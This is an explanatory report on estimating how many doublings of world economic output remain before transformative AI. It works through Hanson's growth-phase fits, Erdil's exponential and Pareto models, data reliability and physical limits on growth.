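# How many economic doublings remain before transformative AI

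## What is counted, and why in doublings

Forecasters usually measure the distance to advanced AI in years. Some instead ask how many more times world output will double before AI changes the pace of growth as drastically as farming and industry once did. One doubling takes a little over twenty years at recent growth rates. Published work supports answers from a small fraction of one doubling to more than ten.

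The approach has two main sources. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a short series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate, and asked when the next might begin. In *phase transitions and agi*, a 2022 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecaster Ege Erdil put the question in its present form. He asked how soon the current period might end, given how many doublings the earlier ones lasted, and whether AI will end it.

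In Erdil's simplest calculation, the present period has about a 10% chance of ending with each doubling, so the median is around seven more doublings, or some 160 years at 3% growth. The fuller model in the same essay gives a median near eleven doublings (own calculation from the essay's inputs). By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work. The end of 2027 is about 0.05 doublings from December 2026 (own calculation).

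The shortest estimates are controversial even among people who work on AI safety. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most of that community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years off than a few months. But five years is only about a fifth of a doubling, so this disagreement makes little difference when counted in doublings. Estimates of 0.05 and eleven doublings differ by a factor of about two hundred, partly because people are counting towards different events.

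### The terms

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, so a year in which all prices doubled and nothing else changed would add nothing to GWP. There are no price statistics for the distant past, so Hanson relied on estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who reasoned that output moved with population because people long lived near subsistence. Hanson therefore states world output as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

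An economic doubling is a twofold rise in gross world product (GWP), and the doubling time is the number of years it takes. A growth phase is a long period with a roughly constant doubling time. The phases usually listed are foraging, farming and industry. A transition is the change from one growth phase to a much faster one. Elapsed doublings are those completed since the industrial phase began. Remaining doublings, the quantity to estimate, are those between now and the start of the next transition.

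This vocabulary implies that growth came in separate phases, but some people think the record shows a single acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, regards it as undisputed that the industrial period is far shorter and faster than the two before it. Someone who sees a single acceleration can still count doublings, but has less reason to expect an abrupt change at the end of the count.

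Karnofsky first defined transformative AI in 2016, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### Converting years into doublings

If GWP grows at a rate *g* each year for *T* years, it ends up (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large. The number of doublings *n* is the power of two that gives the same factor, so

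*n* = *T* · log₂(1 + *g*).

At 3% growth, *g* is 0.03 and log₂(1.03) is 0.043. Each year therefore contributes 0.043 of a doubling, and a whole doubling takes about 23 years. Some other rates, for comparison (own calculations):

| Annual growth of GWP | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 70 years |
| 2% | 0.029 | 35 years |
| 3% | 0.043 | 23 years |
| 6% | 0.084 | 12 years |
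| 10% | 0.138 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 0.379 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 | 1 year |

Real growth varies from year to year, so each year's contribution is calculated separately and added to the total. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). Those three years contribute 0.050, 0.044 and 0.048 of a doubling, or 0.14 in total (own calculation).

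Because the scale is logarithmic, a small number of doublings represents a lot of growth. Seven more would make the world economy 128 times its present size, and ten would make it about 1,000 times as large.

### The case for the unit

Invention takes skilled people and equipment, and a bigger economy has more of both. Hanson suggests two ways this could affect when transitions happen. In the first, a faster way of growing is impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. In the second, the world gets chances to discover one at a rate proportional to the economy's current scale. In either case, output is a better measure of progress toward a transition than years are.

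Hanson returned to the idea in a later essay, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, which argues that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. As support, it cites the long and mostly unsuccessful efforts of firms and governments to raise innovation locally by other means. The essay measures the future in "years-equivalent", meaning the innovation that a year of familiar growth would bring, however long that takes. Counting doublings likewise measures the future by growth instead of calendar time.

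Suppose that AI capable of causing a transition needs an economy four times the size of today's, which is two doublings. These take 47 years at 3% growth and 93 years at 1.5% (own calculation). A forecast in years therefore has to change whenever the growth outlook is revised, while a forecast in doublings does not. The energy shock of 2026 is a smaller and more realistic example. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that an IMF official told Reuters world growth would have dropped to 2.5% this year if countries and companies had not drawn down reserves and switched suppliers. The difference between 2.5% and the expected 3.1% is about 0.008 of a doubling, or a little over two months of growth (own calculation). If AI follows the size of the economy, the lower growth would have delayed it by those two months without changing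 the number of doublings needed.

History also gives some support for counting in doublings rather than years, though only from two cases. In Hanson's preferred fit, world output doubled about nine times during the foraging era and about eight times during the farming era, even though foraging lasted far longer.

The case for counting in doublings is loose in two ways, though. Under steady growth, the world produces about as much during one doubling as in all the time before it. If chances of discovery are strictly proportional to output, each doubling brings twice as many chances as the last, and the transition should come, as Hanson notes, at roughly some predetermined scale. Treating the transition as equally likely in every doubling therefore requires a further assumption, that nobody knows this scale even to within several powers of two. Research also continues when the economy stagnates.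 If GWP stayed flat for a decade, the count of doublings would not change, but ten more years of research would be done. The rule that a slump delays the transition without changing the number of doublings before it holds exactly if the size of the economy is itself the trigger, and only approximately if research accumulates.

The Industrial Revolution also provides evidence against the premise. It began in Britain and the Netherlands and reached China and India late, although China and India had far larger populations. Size was therefore not sufficient, and a theory based on size alone needs to account for why smaller countries industrialized first.

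### Where the unit fails

GWP measures the whole economy, but the part that builds AI is now growing much faster than the rest. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's calculation from company filings in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That is 1.1 doublings in a year, while GWP will complete about 0.044, so this spending is doubling about 25 times as fast (own calculation). The rapid growth has lasted more than one year. The four largest spenders expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, roughly three times what they spent two years ago, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

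Some of the rise reflects higher prices for chips and memory, and not all the money goes to AI. Even after a generous discount for both, AI can change a great deal in a twentieth of a doubling. An investment bust could also set AI back by years while GWP kept growing, so that doublings accumulated with little AI progress. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months.

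In Hanson's framework, parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the whole limits them. In a transition, which is very rare, one of these parts instead transforms the economy until everything grows at its pace. The two cases look alike at the start, so a sector growing much faster than the rest could be a sign of a coming transition or an ordinary boom.

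Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, objects on different grounds in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that growth in GWP would be an effect of advances in AI, so extrapolating GWP to predict AI is like extrapolating the world's temperature to predict how much fuel people will burn. This is a strong objection to using a growth curve to date AI. It has less force against the argument from scale, in which a larger economy pays for more research and so helps cause the advance. Counting in economic doublings looks most useful when the transition is far off and nobody can name the technology behind it. It is least useful when one sector is already growing much faster than the rest, which is a fair description of 2026.

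### Two places to stop counting

Writers end the count of doublings either at the arrival of AI that could cause a transition or when growth has actually sped up.

The usual definitions blur the two endpoints. Karnofsky's examples of AI that "precipitates" a transition were abilities, such as outperforming humans in a wide array of jobs, although the word suggests an event in the growth statistics. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it was far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A later definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Kokotajlo quotes, requires software that would make the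 world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition describes the first endpoint, even though it mentions growth, because software could meet it before anyone had deployed it widely.

Other definitions are explicitly about ability. In his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes AI that "could readily perform" essentially all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Zvi Mowshowitz asks "Time Until What?" in a heading of *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and observes that people in the debate are talking about different things.

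Economic growth could lag AI ability by years. Kokotajlo argues that the first capable systems may cost too much for most work, and that new products need designs, tests and factories before they add to output. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers had taken most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up in earnest only around 1850. He thinks the decisive events with AI, including the loss of any real chance to steer it, could likewise come before any visible change in GWP, though they could also come after.

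The choice of endpoint matters more for short forecasts than for long ones. A five-year lag at 3% growth adds 0.2 of a doubling, which barely changes an estimate of seven but makes the 0.05 implied by a forecast for 2027 five times as large (own calculation). Waiting for very fast growth adds more. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, expects a "slow takeoff", in which GWP completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, as Kokotajlo reports. In that case, a count that runs until the one-year doubling begins includes at least one doubling that belongs to the transition itself. Counting to the start of the transition avoids this, but observers may recognise that endpoint only afterwards.

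### Outside view, inside view and Bayes factor

Suppose a town plans to finish a bridge in two years. An outside view sets the plans aside and estimates the chance of success from similar projects. If two of the last ten such bridges opened on time, the estimate is 20%. An inside view is based on the details of this bridge, its contractor and its permits. Both can mislead, because the ten earlier bridges may differ from this one in some way that matters, and the details of a single project tend to make its plan look better than it is.

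A Bayes factor lets one combine the two. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the steel has arrived by the sixth month, which happens in 90% of projects that finish on time and 30% of those that finish late. The Bayes factor is 90/30, or 3. The outside view gave odds of 2 to 8 that the bridge would finish on time. Multiplying by 3 makes them 6 to 8, a chance of about 43%, so the bridge will still probably be late.

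For AI, the ten bridges correspond to the earlier growth phases, and the steel corresponds to the present state of the technology. Erdil wrote the 2022 essay as a corrective to most forecasts of transformative AI at the time, which focused on the state of the technology and gave the earlier growth phases little or no weight.

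## Counting the doublings in past growth phases

Foraging and farming are the only growth phases that have ended, so the outside view has to be based on them. To count their doublings, Hanson needed a series of world output going back to the first humans.

### Building the series from population

Most of the data came from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies population by income per person. The population figures, compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, start at about 125,000 people in one million BC and reach 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. For income after 1820, De Long used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He estimated earlier incomes from a pattern in the data between 1820 and the Second World War. When world population grew one percentage point a year faster, income per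 person was about $1,165 higher, in 1990 dollars. De Long took this to mean that population grows faster the further people live above subsistence. Ancient populations grew very slowly, so ancient incomes must have been close to subsistence.

De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and Maddison's figures do not account for the wider choice. De Long therefore multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by four, which adds two doublings. He called this step somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it.

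Hanson used the adjusted series but dropped its pre-10,000 BC figures, which were based on forty-year-old speculations from a single source. He replaced them with two newer estimates of ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points in total.

### Two ways of joining the phases

Hanson's simpler fit is a sum of four exponentials, each with its own doubling time. Each faster exponential starts out much smaller than the slower one before it, but eventually overtakes it and from then on determines how fast the total grows. Hanson dates the start of each phase to the year when its exponential becomes the largest. The fit misses the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola, which also reaches infinite output in 2004.

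One of the four terms, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious meaning. It dominates from 1730 to 1903, between farming and industry. Hanson thinks it appears only because the industrial transition was too gradual for a simple sum to match, though a sum of three terms fits visibly worse.

He therefore tried three exponentials joined by a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists often use to combine two inputs. If *x* is the output of the older way of growing and *y* that of the newer one, total output is

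*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

The exponent *a* sets how abrupt the transition is. When *a* is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When *a* is very large, the total equals the larger part, so growth switches at once to the faster rate. When *a* is close to 0, the change is very slow. The exponent has this effect because the total's growth rate is a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, in which the newer part has the weight *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). If the newer part is a tenth the size of the older one, its weight is 9% when *a* is 1, 0.4% when *a* is 2.4, and 45% when *a* is 0.094 (own calculation).

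The last two values are Hanson's estimates. The exponent for the change from foraging to farming is 2.4, which implies a sharp break. Hanson finds this plausible because foraging and farming competed for the same land and labour. The exponent for the change from farming to industry is 0.094. This transition was smooth because each sector helped the other grow: better farming released workers for factories, and industrial techniques spread back to the farms.

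| Phase | Doubling time, sum | Start, sum | Doublings, sum | Doubling time, CES | Start, CES | Doublings, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

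The CES fit has the same number of free parameters as the sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Hanson prefers it, but it is hard to tell from an improvement of that size which is right.

In Hanson's formula, industry starts to dominate only in 2020, which is surprisingly late. The programmer Hal Finney at first took the date for a typo when he commented on a draft that gave it as 2019, as Hanson's emailed reply (2000) shows. Hanson's explanation is that the industrial transition is still under way, with output having doubled about every fifteen years over the last century and the doubling time slowly falling toward six. He later put this in plain language in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Erdil gives the more ordinary explanation that industry took two centuries to reach most of the world, and a formula fitted to world totals can only represent that spread as one long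 transition.

Recent growth favours Erdil, because the acceleration that Hanson's fit needs has not happened. With Hanson's parameters, the CES formula implies that world output should be growing at nearly 6% a year in 2026, on its way to almost 12% (own calculation). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects 3.2%, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, but adding this to the OECD figure still gives less than 4%.

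### What the count for a phase measures

For each phase in the table, Hanson counts doublings by comparing output at the end of the phase with what the earlier phases alone would have produced by then. The result can therefore differ from the number of times output doubled between two dates. No kind of economy existed before foraging, so its 8.9 doublings are just the length of the phase divided by its doubling time.

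The number of industrial doublings depends heavily on where the count starts. De Long's preferred series puts world output in 2000 at about $41 trillion in 1990 dollars. Removing 9.2 doublings leaves about $70 billion, which is what foraging and farming would have produced by themselves in 2000 according to the CES fit. World output passed that level between 1500 and 1600 in De Long's figures, so the fit counts some growth as industrial that took place before anyone had built a steam engine. A direct count from the same series gives 8.7 doublings from 1700 to 2000 and 5.2 from 1900 to 2000 (own calculations).

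Erdil's probability model uses 8.9 and 7.5 doublings as its two observations of completed phases. It compares them with a direct count for the present phase, so the past and present figures are defined slightly differently.

### Hanson's dates for the next transition

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the present phase would last for as many doublings as some earlier phase had, which gives one sample date for each earlier phase. He also included the evolution of large brains before humans existed for comparison. The largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years over 550 million years, or roughly 16 times.

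| What has to match the earlier phase | Unnamed phase | Farming | Foraging | Brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output, sum fit | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Growth in total output, CES fit | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Growth of the industrial part once it leads, CES fit | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The lower two rows use the same data, fit and past counts but start counting at different points, so one puts the next transition thirty to fifty years overdue and the other puts it forty to fifty years away. If total output matters, the count includes everything industry has added since its beginnings, which had already reached farming's 7.6 doublings by 1976. The count begins in 2020 if only the industrial part's own growth after taking the lead matters. At 6.3 years per doubling, 7.6 doublings would then take 48 years, until 2067 or 2068 (own calculation).

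That date also depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, and the world economy is doubling far more slowly than that. GWP has completed only about 0.3 doublings since 2020. If 7.6 to 8.9 doublings of GWP must follow 2020, between 7.3 and 8.6 remain, and at 3% growth they would take until about 2200 or later (own calculation). Hanson's paper therefore supports anything from zero to more than eight remaining doublings, depending on which rule is used, and the historical record cannot establish which rule is right.

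Hanson checked both fits by using only the data up to 1900 and predicting the century that followed. Output grew by a factor of 37. The sum of exponentials predicted 35. The CES fit predicted 22, mainly because it put the start of industrial dominance near 2060 instead of 2020, but it got the new doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the timing of a transition, which determines how many doublings remain, is harder to estimate than the speed of growth after it.

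Even the good result deserves less weight, because a forecaster in 1900 could not have produced it. De Long's figures for earlier centuries rely on a relationship that he estimated partly from twentieth-century data, and Hanson chose his formulas knowing how the century had turned out. Hanson's confidence also seems to have dropped a little during 2000. In May he wrote that it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. In the December abstract, he wrote that the record only "weakly" suggested one.

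### Doublings since the Industrial Revolution

The doublings in the present growth phase have to be counted directly. Erdil estimates that there have been around ten over roughly two hundred years, and newer data can be used to check this estimate.

No single survey covers both 1700 and today. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from two of Maddison's databases, one for 1820 to 1990 and an older one for earlier years. This method suits a count of doublings well, since the count depends only on the ratio of GDP between two years.

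HumanProgress gives inflation-adjusted world output as $430 billion in 1500, $1.2 trillion in 1820, $3.4 trillion in 1900 and $121 trillion in 2018. Output therefore grew about a hundredfold from 1820 to 2018, or 6.7 doublings. Growth from 2019 to 2026 adds another 0.31 of a doubling. This calculation assumes 6% total growth for 2019 to 2021, which include the pandemic slump, but a different guess for those years would barely change the result. For later years, it uses growth of 3.2% in 2022 and 2.8% in 2023, from the World Bank data in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*; 3.3% in 2024, from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025); and the OECD's figures of 3.5% for 2025 and 3.2% for 2026.

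The table shows this alongside De Long's two series. De Long's figures stop in 2000, so the calculation extends them to 2018 at 3.1% growth a year, the average since 1900 in the HumanProgress data, and adds the same 0.31 doublings for the years after that. It also interpolates where a series has no figure for the starting year. All the entries are this report's own calculations.

| Counting from | HumanProgress | De Long, without new goods | De Long, with new goods |
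|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 1820 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 1900 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The HumanProgress entry for 1700 is probably a little low, because it assumes steady growth from 1500 to 1820, whereas De Long's figures show growth picking up after 1700.

Only one entry comes near Erdil's ten doublings, and it uses both the earliest start date and the fourfold allowance for new goods. Counting from two hundred years ago, as Erdil's dating suggests, gives about seven doublings without the allowance and fewer than nine with it.

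There are good reasons to leave out De Long's allowance for new goods. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) rejects it, partly because the factor of four is openly arbitrary. De Long had argued that he would be very unhappy if he could spend his income only on goods that existed before 1800. Newberry answers that a fair comparison would also give De Long the memories of someone who grew up in 1800 and had never known anything else. New goods such as metal tools, glass and printed books also appeared during the farming phase, but De Long made no allowance for them. Applying the allowance only to industry overstates the number of doublings in the present phase relative to farming. Official statistics, which will be used to measure future growth, also have no such multiplier.

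Seven or eight elapsed doublings is therefore a better estimate than ten. Measured in doublings, the present phase would then be about as long as farming and slightly shorter than foraging, whereas with Erdil's ten it would be the longest of the three. If a phase's chance of ending per doubling is estimated as one divided by the number of doublings it has survived, that chance rises from Erdil's 10% to about 13% or 14%.

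### How reliable the ancient figures are

Counting in doublings limits the effect of bad data, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the count by only one. But the errors in ancient population figures may be much larger than a factor of two.

Newberry reviewed the main datasets and judged them all to be of surprisingly poor quality. Genetic and archaeological evidence is too patchy to give world population totals over many millennia, so researchers rely on educated guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the most influential source, based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes their half-joking admission that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky" for the early figures.

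Agreement between the datasets is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers copied from one another. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s. Kremer took most of his figures from McEvedy and Jones, De Long took his from Kremer, and Hanson took his from De Long. De Long remarked that the similarity of the estimates did not make them correct. The one outlier he found put the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure. If that were right, farming would have begun from a base three doublings higher, and the number of doublings in the farming phase would fall from 7.6 to fewer than five (own calculation).

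HYDE, the population database that Newberry considers the best available, has rough published error ranges of 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BC. An error of 25% in 1700 changes the count of elapsed doublings by at most 0.4. If the true population in 10,000 BC was 95% below the estimate, there have been over four more doublings since then than the estimate implies (own calculations).

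The exact date farming began matters much less. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report on a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan, where many artefacts typical of much later sites suggest that farming villages had very early roots. But early growth was so slow that moving the start of farming from 5000 BC back to 10,000 BC adds only half a doubling in De Long's series (own calculation).

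The record is weakest for foraging. Hanson's count of 8.9 doublings in that phase rests on three population figures: 10,000 people two million years ago, 500,000 in 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. The rise from the first to the last accounts for 8.6 of those doublings (own calculation). Nothing between those dates shows that growth was steady, and HYDE suggests that foragers had no sustained population growth.

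Erdil points out that the foraging phase may also have been a tenth as long, starting around 200,000 BC instead of 2 million BC. How this changes the count depends on the population at the later date. If it was still only ten thousand, the same eight or nine doublings happened ten times as fast, and Erdil's argument is unaffected. But De Long's series already has a million people in 300,000 BC, and growing from there to 4 million takes only two doublings. A foraging phase that begins with our own species could therefore contain about two doublings instead of 8.9, which would make an early end to the present phase look considerably more likely.

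### Whether two transitions can support a forecast

Only two growth phases have ended, and better data would not change that. A reader of Erdil's essay objected that two cases are no basis for expecting a third transition of the same kind. The reader also argued that the word "phase" suggests an underlying law, when foraging, farming and industry may be three periods with little in common.

Erdil conceded that the essay did not give enough evidence to justify the word, and said that he had used only the number of doublings in each past phase. But the objection applies equally to the assumption that present growth will continue. Any forecast of economic transitions needs some model, and a constant-growth model fits the past few thousand years very badly. A model with phases fits far better and needs only two or three more parameters. Erdil adjusted his own forecasts away from the phase model's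 output.

This is a fair defence of giving the model some weight, but it does not show that the number of doublings in a phase is stable. The best evidence for stability is how close 8.9 and 7.6 are, which is not very remarkable. If phases ended purely at random, with the same chance in every doubling, two of them would come out this close about 8% of the time (own calculation). Both counts are also uncertain by several doublings, so the match may be an accident of the data. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky similarly sees no very strong reason for growth phases to follow a pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

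Going further back would enlarge the sample. Erdil mentions the origin of life, the burst of new animal forms about 500 million years ago and the emergence of general intelligence as possible earlier transitions, but he left them out of his calculation because so little is known about them. Hanson similarly uses brain growth as an earlier phase. Erdil also warns that successive transitions may not concern the same quantity. For example, aluminium vapour cooled almost to absolute zero condenses, then freezes, then becomes a superconductor. The first two changes are similar, but the last is a change in a different property. Hanson notes that brain size is not obviously a form of economic output, so the 16 doublings behind his dates of 2162, 2072 and 2120 deserve little weight.

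Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, criticise the wider habit of fitting one curve to very different stretches of history. Their example is Theodore Modis, a forecaster who in 2005 fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to level off at around 72%. The US share is now about 92% and still rising. Modis misjudged where the growth would stop even though he had far better data than anyone has for the Stone Age.

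## From two past phases to a probability distribution

The two past phases lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the present one has lasted about ten so far. To get a probability distribution from these figures, a forecaster has to assume how the lengths of growth phases vary. In the Metaculus essay, Erdil tried two main assumptions. One gives a median of about 11 further doublings and the other about 175. A third assumption, at least as reasonable as his, gives about three.

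Erdil presented his results as graphs produced by random sampling on a computer, but both models also have exact solutions. The formulas and figures below are this report's own calculations, except where the text attributes them to a source.

### The exponential model

In the model Erdil prefers, a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has already lasted. If λ is the rate at which phases end, the chance that a phase lasts more than *d* doublings is *e*^(−λ*d*), which is an exponential distribution. At a rate of 0.1, a phase has roughly a 10% chance of ending in each doubling and lasts ten doublings on average.

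Nobody knows λ, so the calculation needs a prior, a set of weights given to its possible values before looking at any data. Erdil uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for assuming as little as possible. Here it is 1/λ, which gives rates between 0.01 and 0.1 the same total weight as rates between 0.1 and 1. With this prior, the forecast is also the same whether one works with the rate or the average length of a phase.

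The two completed phases come next. For a given λ, the probability density of a phase lasting exactly *d* doublings is λ*e*^(−λ*d*). For phases of 8.9 and 7.5 together it is λ²*e*^(−16.4λ), because the two lengths add up to 16.4. Multiplying this by the prior gives new weights proportional to

λ · *e*^(−16.4λ),

which statisticians call a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 16.4.

The present phase has also reached ten doublings without ending, which has probability *e*^(−10λ). Multiplying by this changes the 16.4 to 26.4. The chance of lasting another *x* doublings is *e*^(−λ*x*) for any one value of λ, and averaging over all the values with their weights gives

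*S*(*x*) = (26.4 / (26.4 + *x*))².

*S*(*x*) is the probability that more than *x* doublings remain. The exponent is the number of phases that have ended, and 26.4 is the number of doublings it took to see those two endings.

| Remaining doublings | Years at 3% growth | Chance of a transition by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 7% |
| 2 | 47 | 14% |
| 5 | 117 | 29% |
| 10.9 | 256 | 50% |
| 26.4 | 619 | 75% |
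| 57 | 1,340 | 90% |

From his graph, Erdil puts two further doublings at roughly the 14th percentile, and the formula gives 13.6%. Without an update on the ten doublings already elapsed in the present phase, the figure would have been 21%, so the match also confirms that he made that update.

These are the chances of a transition from any cause. A century at 3% growth is 4.3 doublings, and the formula gives a 26% chance of a transition in that time. Erdil thinks that if a transition comes within about a century, there is a 65% chance that AI will cause it, since he cannot tell a plausible story about any other technology now in sight. The chance of a transition caused by AI within a century is therefore about 17%. He adds that if something else caused the transition, advanced AI would probably follow soon after.

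### The 10% shortcut

Later in the essay, Erdil replaces all this with his simpler estimate of a 10% chance per doubling. The chance of getting through seven doublings is then 0.9⁷, or 48%, so his median is about seven.

Erdil calls the 10% a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that would make the evidence most probable. But the maximum likelihood estimate from a single phase that has not ended is zero, and it would be 10% only if the phase ended today. The three phases together contain two endings in 26.4 doublings, or 7.6% per doubling, and a fixed rate of 7.6% gives a median of about nine more doublings. The full model's median is eleven because it allows for uncertainty about the rate. The true rate could be 2%, in which case the phase would probably last for dozens more doublings, and that possibility raises the median. He describes the constant rate as rather optimistic, by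 which he means early.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that an unbroken run will end on the next trial. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones. If every possible share is equally likely at the start, then after *n* white balls in a row, the next ball is black with probability 1/(*n* + 2). After ten doublings without a transition, this formula gives an 8% chance of one at the next doubling, between the 7% from Erdil's full model and the 10% from the shortcut.

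Using the shortcut instead of the full model makes little difference for the next few doublings. The shortcut gives a 19% chance of a transition within two doublings, and the full model gives 14%. The two differ more over longer horizons because the shortcut's fixed rate makes very long phases unlikely. The shortcut's 90th percentile is 22 doublings, while the full model's is 57.

### The Pareto model

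Erdil's other model uses a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail. A phase is equally likely to end during each equal *proportional* increase in its length, rather than during each additional doubling as under an exponential distribution. The longer a phase has lasted, the less likely it is to end during the next doubling. A Pareto variable needs a minimum above zero, so Erdil applies the distribution to the number of doublings plus one. A phase that has lasted 1 doubling is then as likely to end before reaching 3 as a phase that has lasted 10 is to end before reaching 21, since each increase doubles the number plus one.

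The arithmetic is nearly the same as before, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponentially distributed. Adding one to each count and taking natural logarithms turns 8.9, 7.5 and 10 into 2.29, 2.14 and 2.40, which add up to 6.83. The chance that more than *x* doublings remain is

*S*(*x*) = (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + *x*)/11)))².

This gives a 5% chance of a transition within two doublings, a 10% chance within five, and a median of 175 doublings. The upper percentiles are absurdly high, with the 75th at about 10,000 doublings and the 90th at over 28 million.

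Erdil includes the Pareto version mainly to show how much the choice of model matters. He objects that the number of doublings is already a logarithm of growth, so a heavy tail in doublings implies a far more extreme tail in output. The Pareto model gives about a 25% chance that more than 9,000 doublings remain, and he asks how confident anyone can be that 9,000 are even physically possible.

### Physical limits on the number of doublings

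The limit is probably much lower than 9,000. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

Those 8,200 years contain 234 doublings. Karnofsky also considers faster growth, with output doubling every year for 250 years (250 doublings) or every month for 20 years (240 doublings). The limit is nearly the same number of doublings whatever the growth rate, so it is more natural to state in doublings than in years. Using his high estimate of 5.4×10⁶⁹ atoms, the economy would need 232 doublings to reach the equivalent of one present-day world economy per atom.

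The exponential model gives a 1% chance that more than 232 doublings remain, an outcome Karnofsky considers close to impossible. The Pareto model gives that outcome a 47% chance, so Erdil was right to reject the model in that form.

The Pareto model can be repaired, though, by assuming that the transition comes within the next 232 doublings and rescaling the probabilities. Its median then drops from 175 to 23, and the chance of a transition within two doublings rises from 5% to 9%. The same assumption moves the exponential model's median only from 10.9 to 10.7. Physical limits therefore remove most, but not all, of the difference between the two models. Ord warns that with tails this heavy, averages and extreme percentiles depend on durations far beyond anything in the data, where some new phenomenon may cut the distribution off. He considers medians safer, but here the limit removes so much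 probability that even the median is unreliable.

GWP measures what people will pay for things, not how much matter they use, so the atom limit is not a law of physics. Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that growing creativity could keep improving life without using more material, and he replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In the original post he had accepted that such an economy is imaginable, but thought it would require far more change in human life than all of history has brought. If so, the objection does little to support the Pareto model. It doesn't explain how the industrial phase could last for hundreds of doublings, because a change that large would surely end it.

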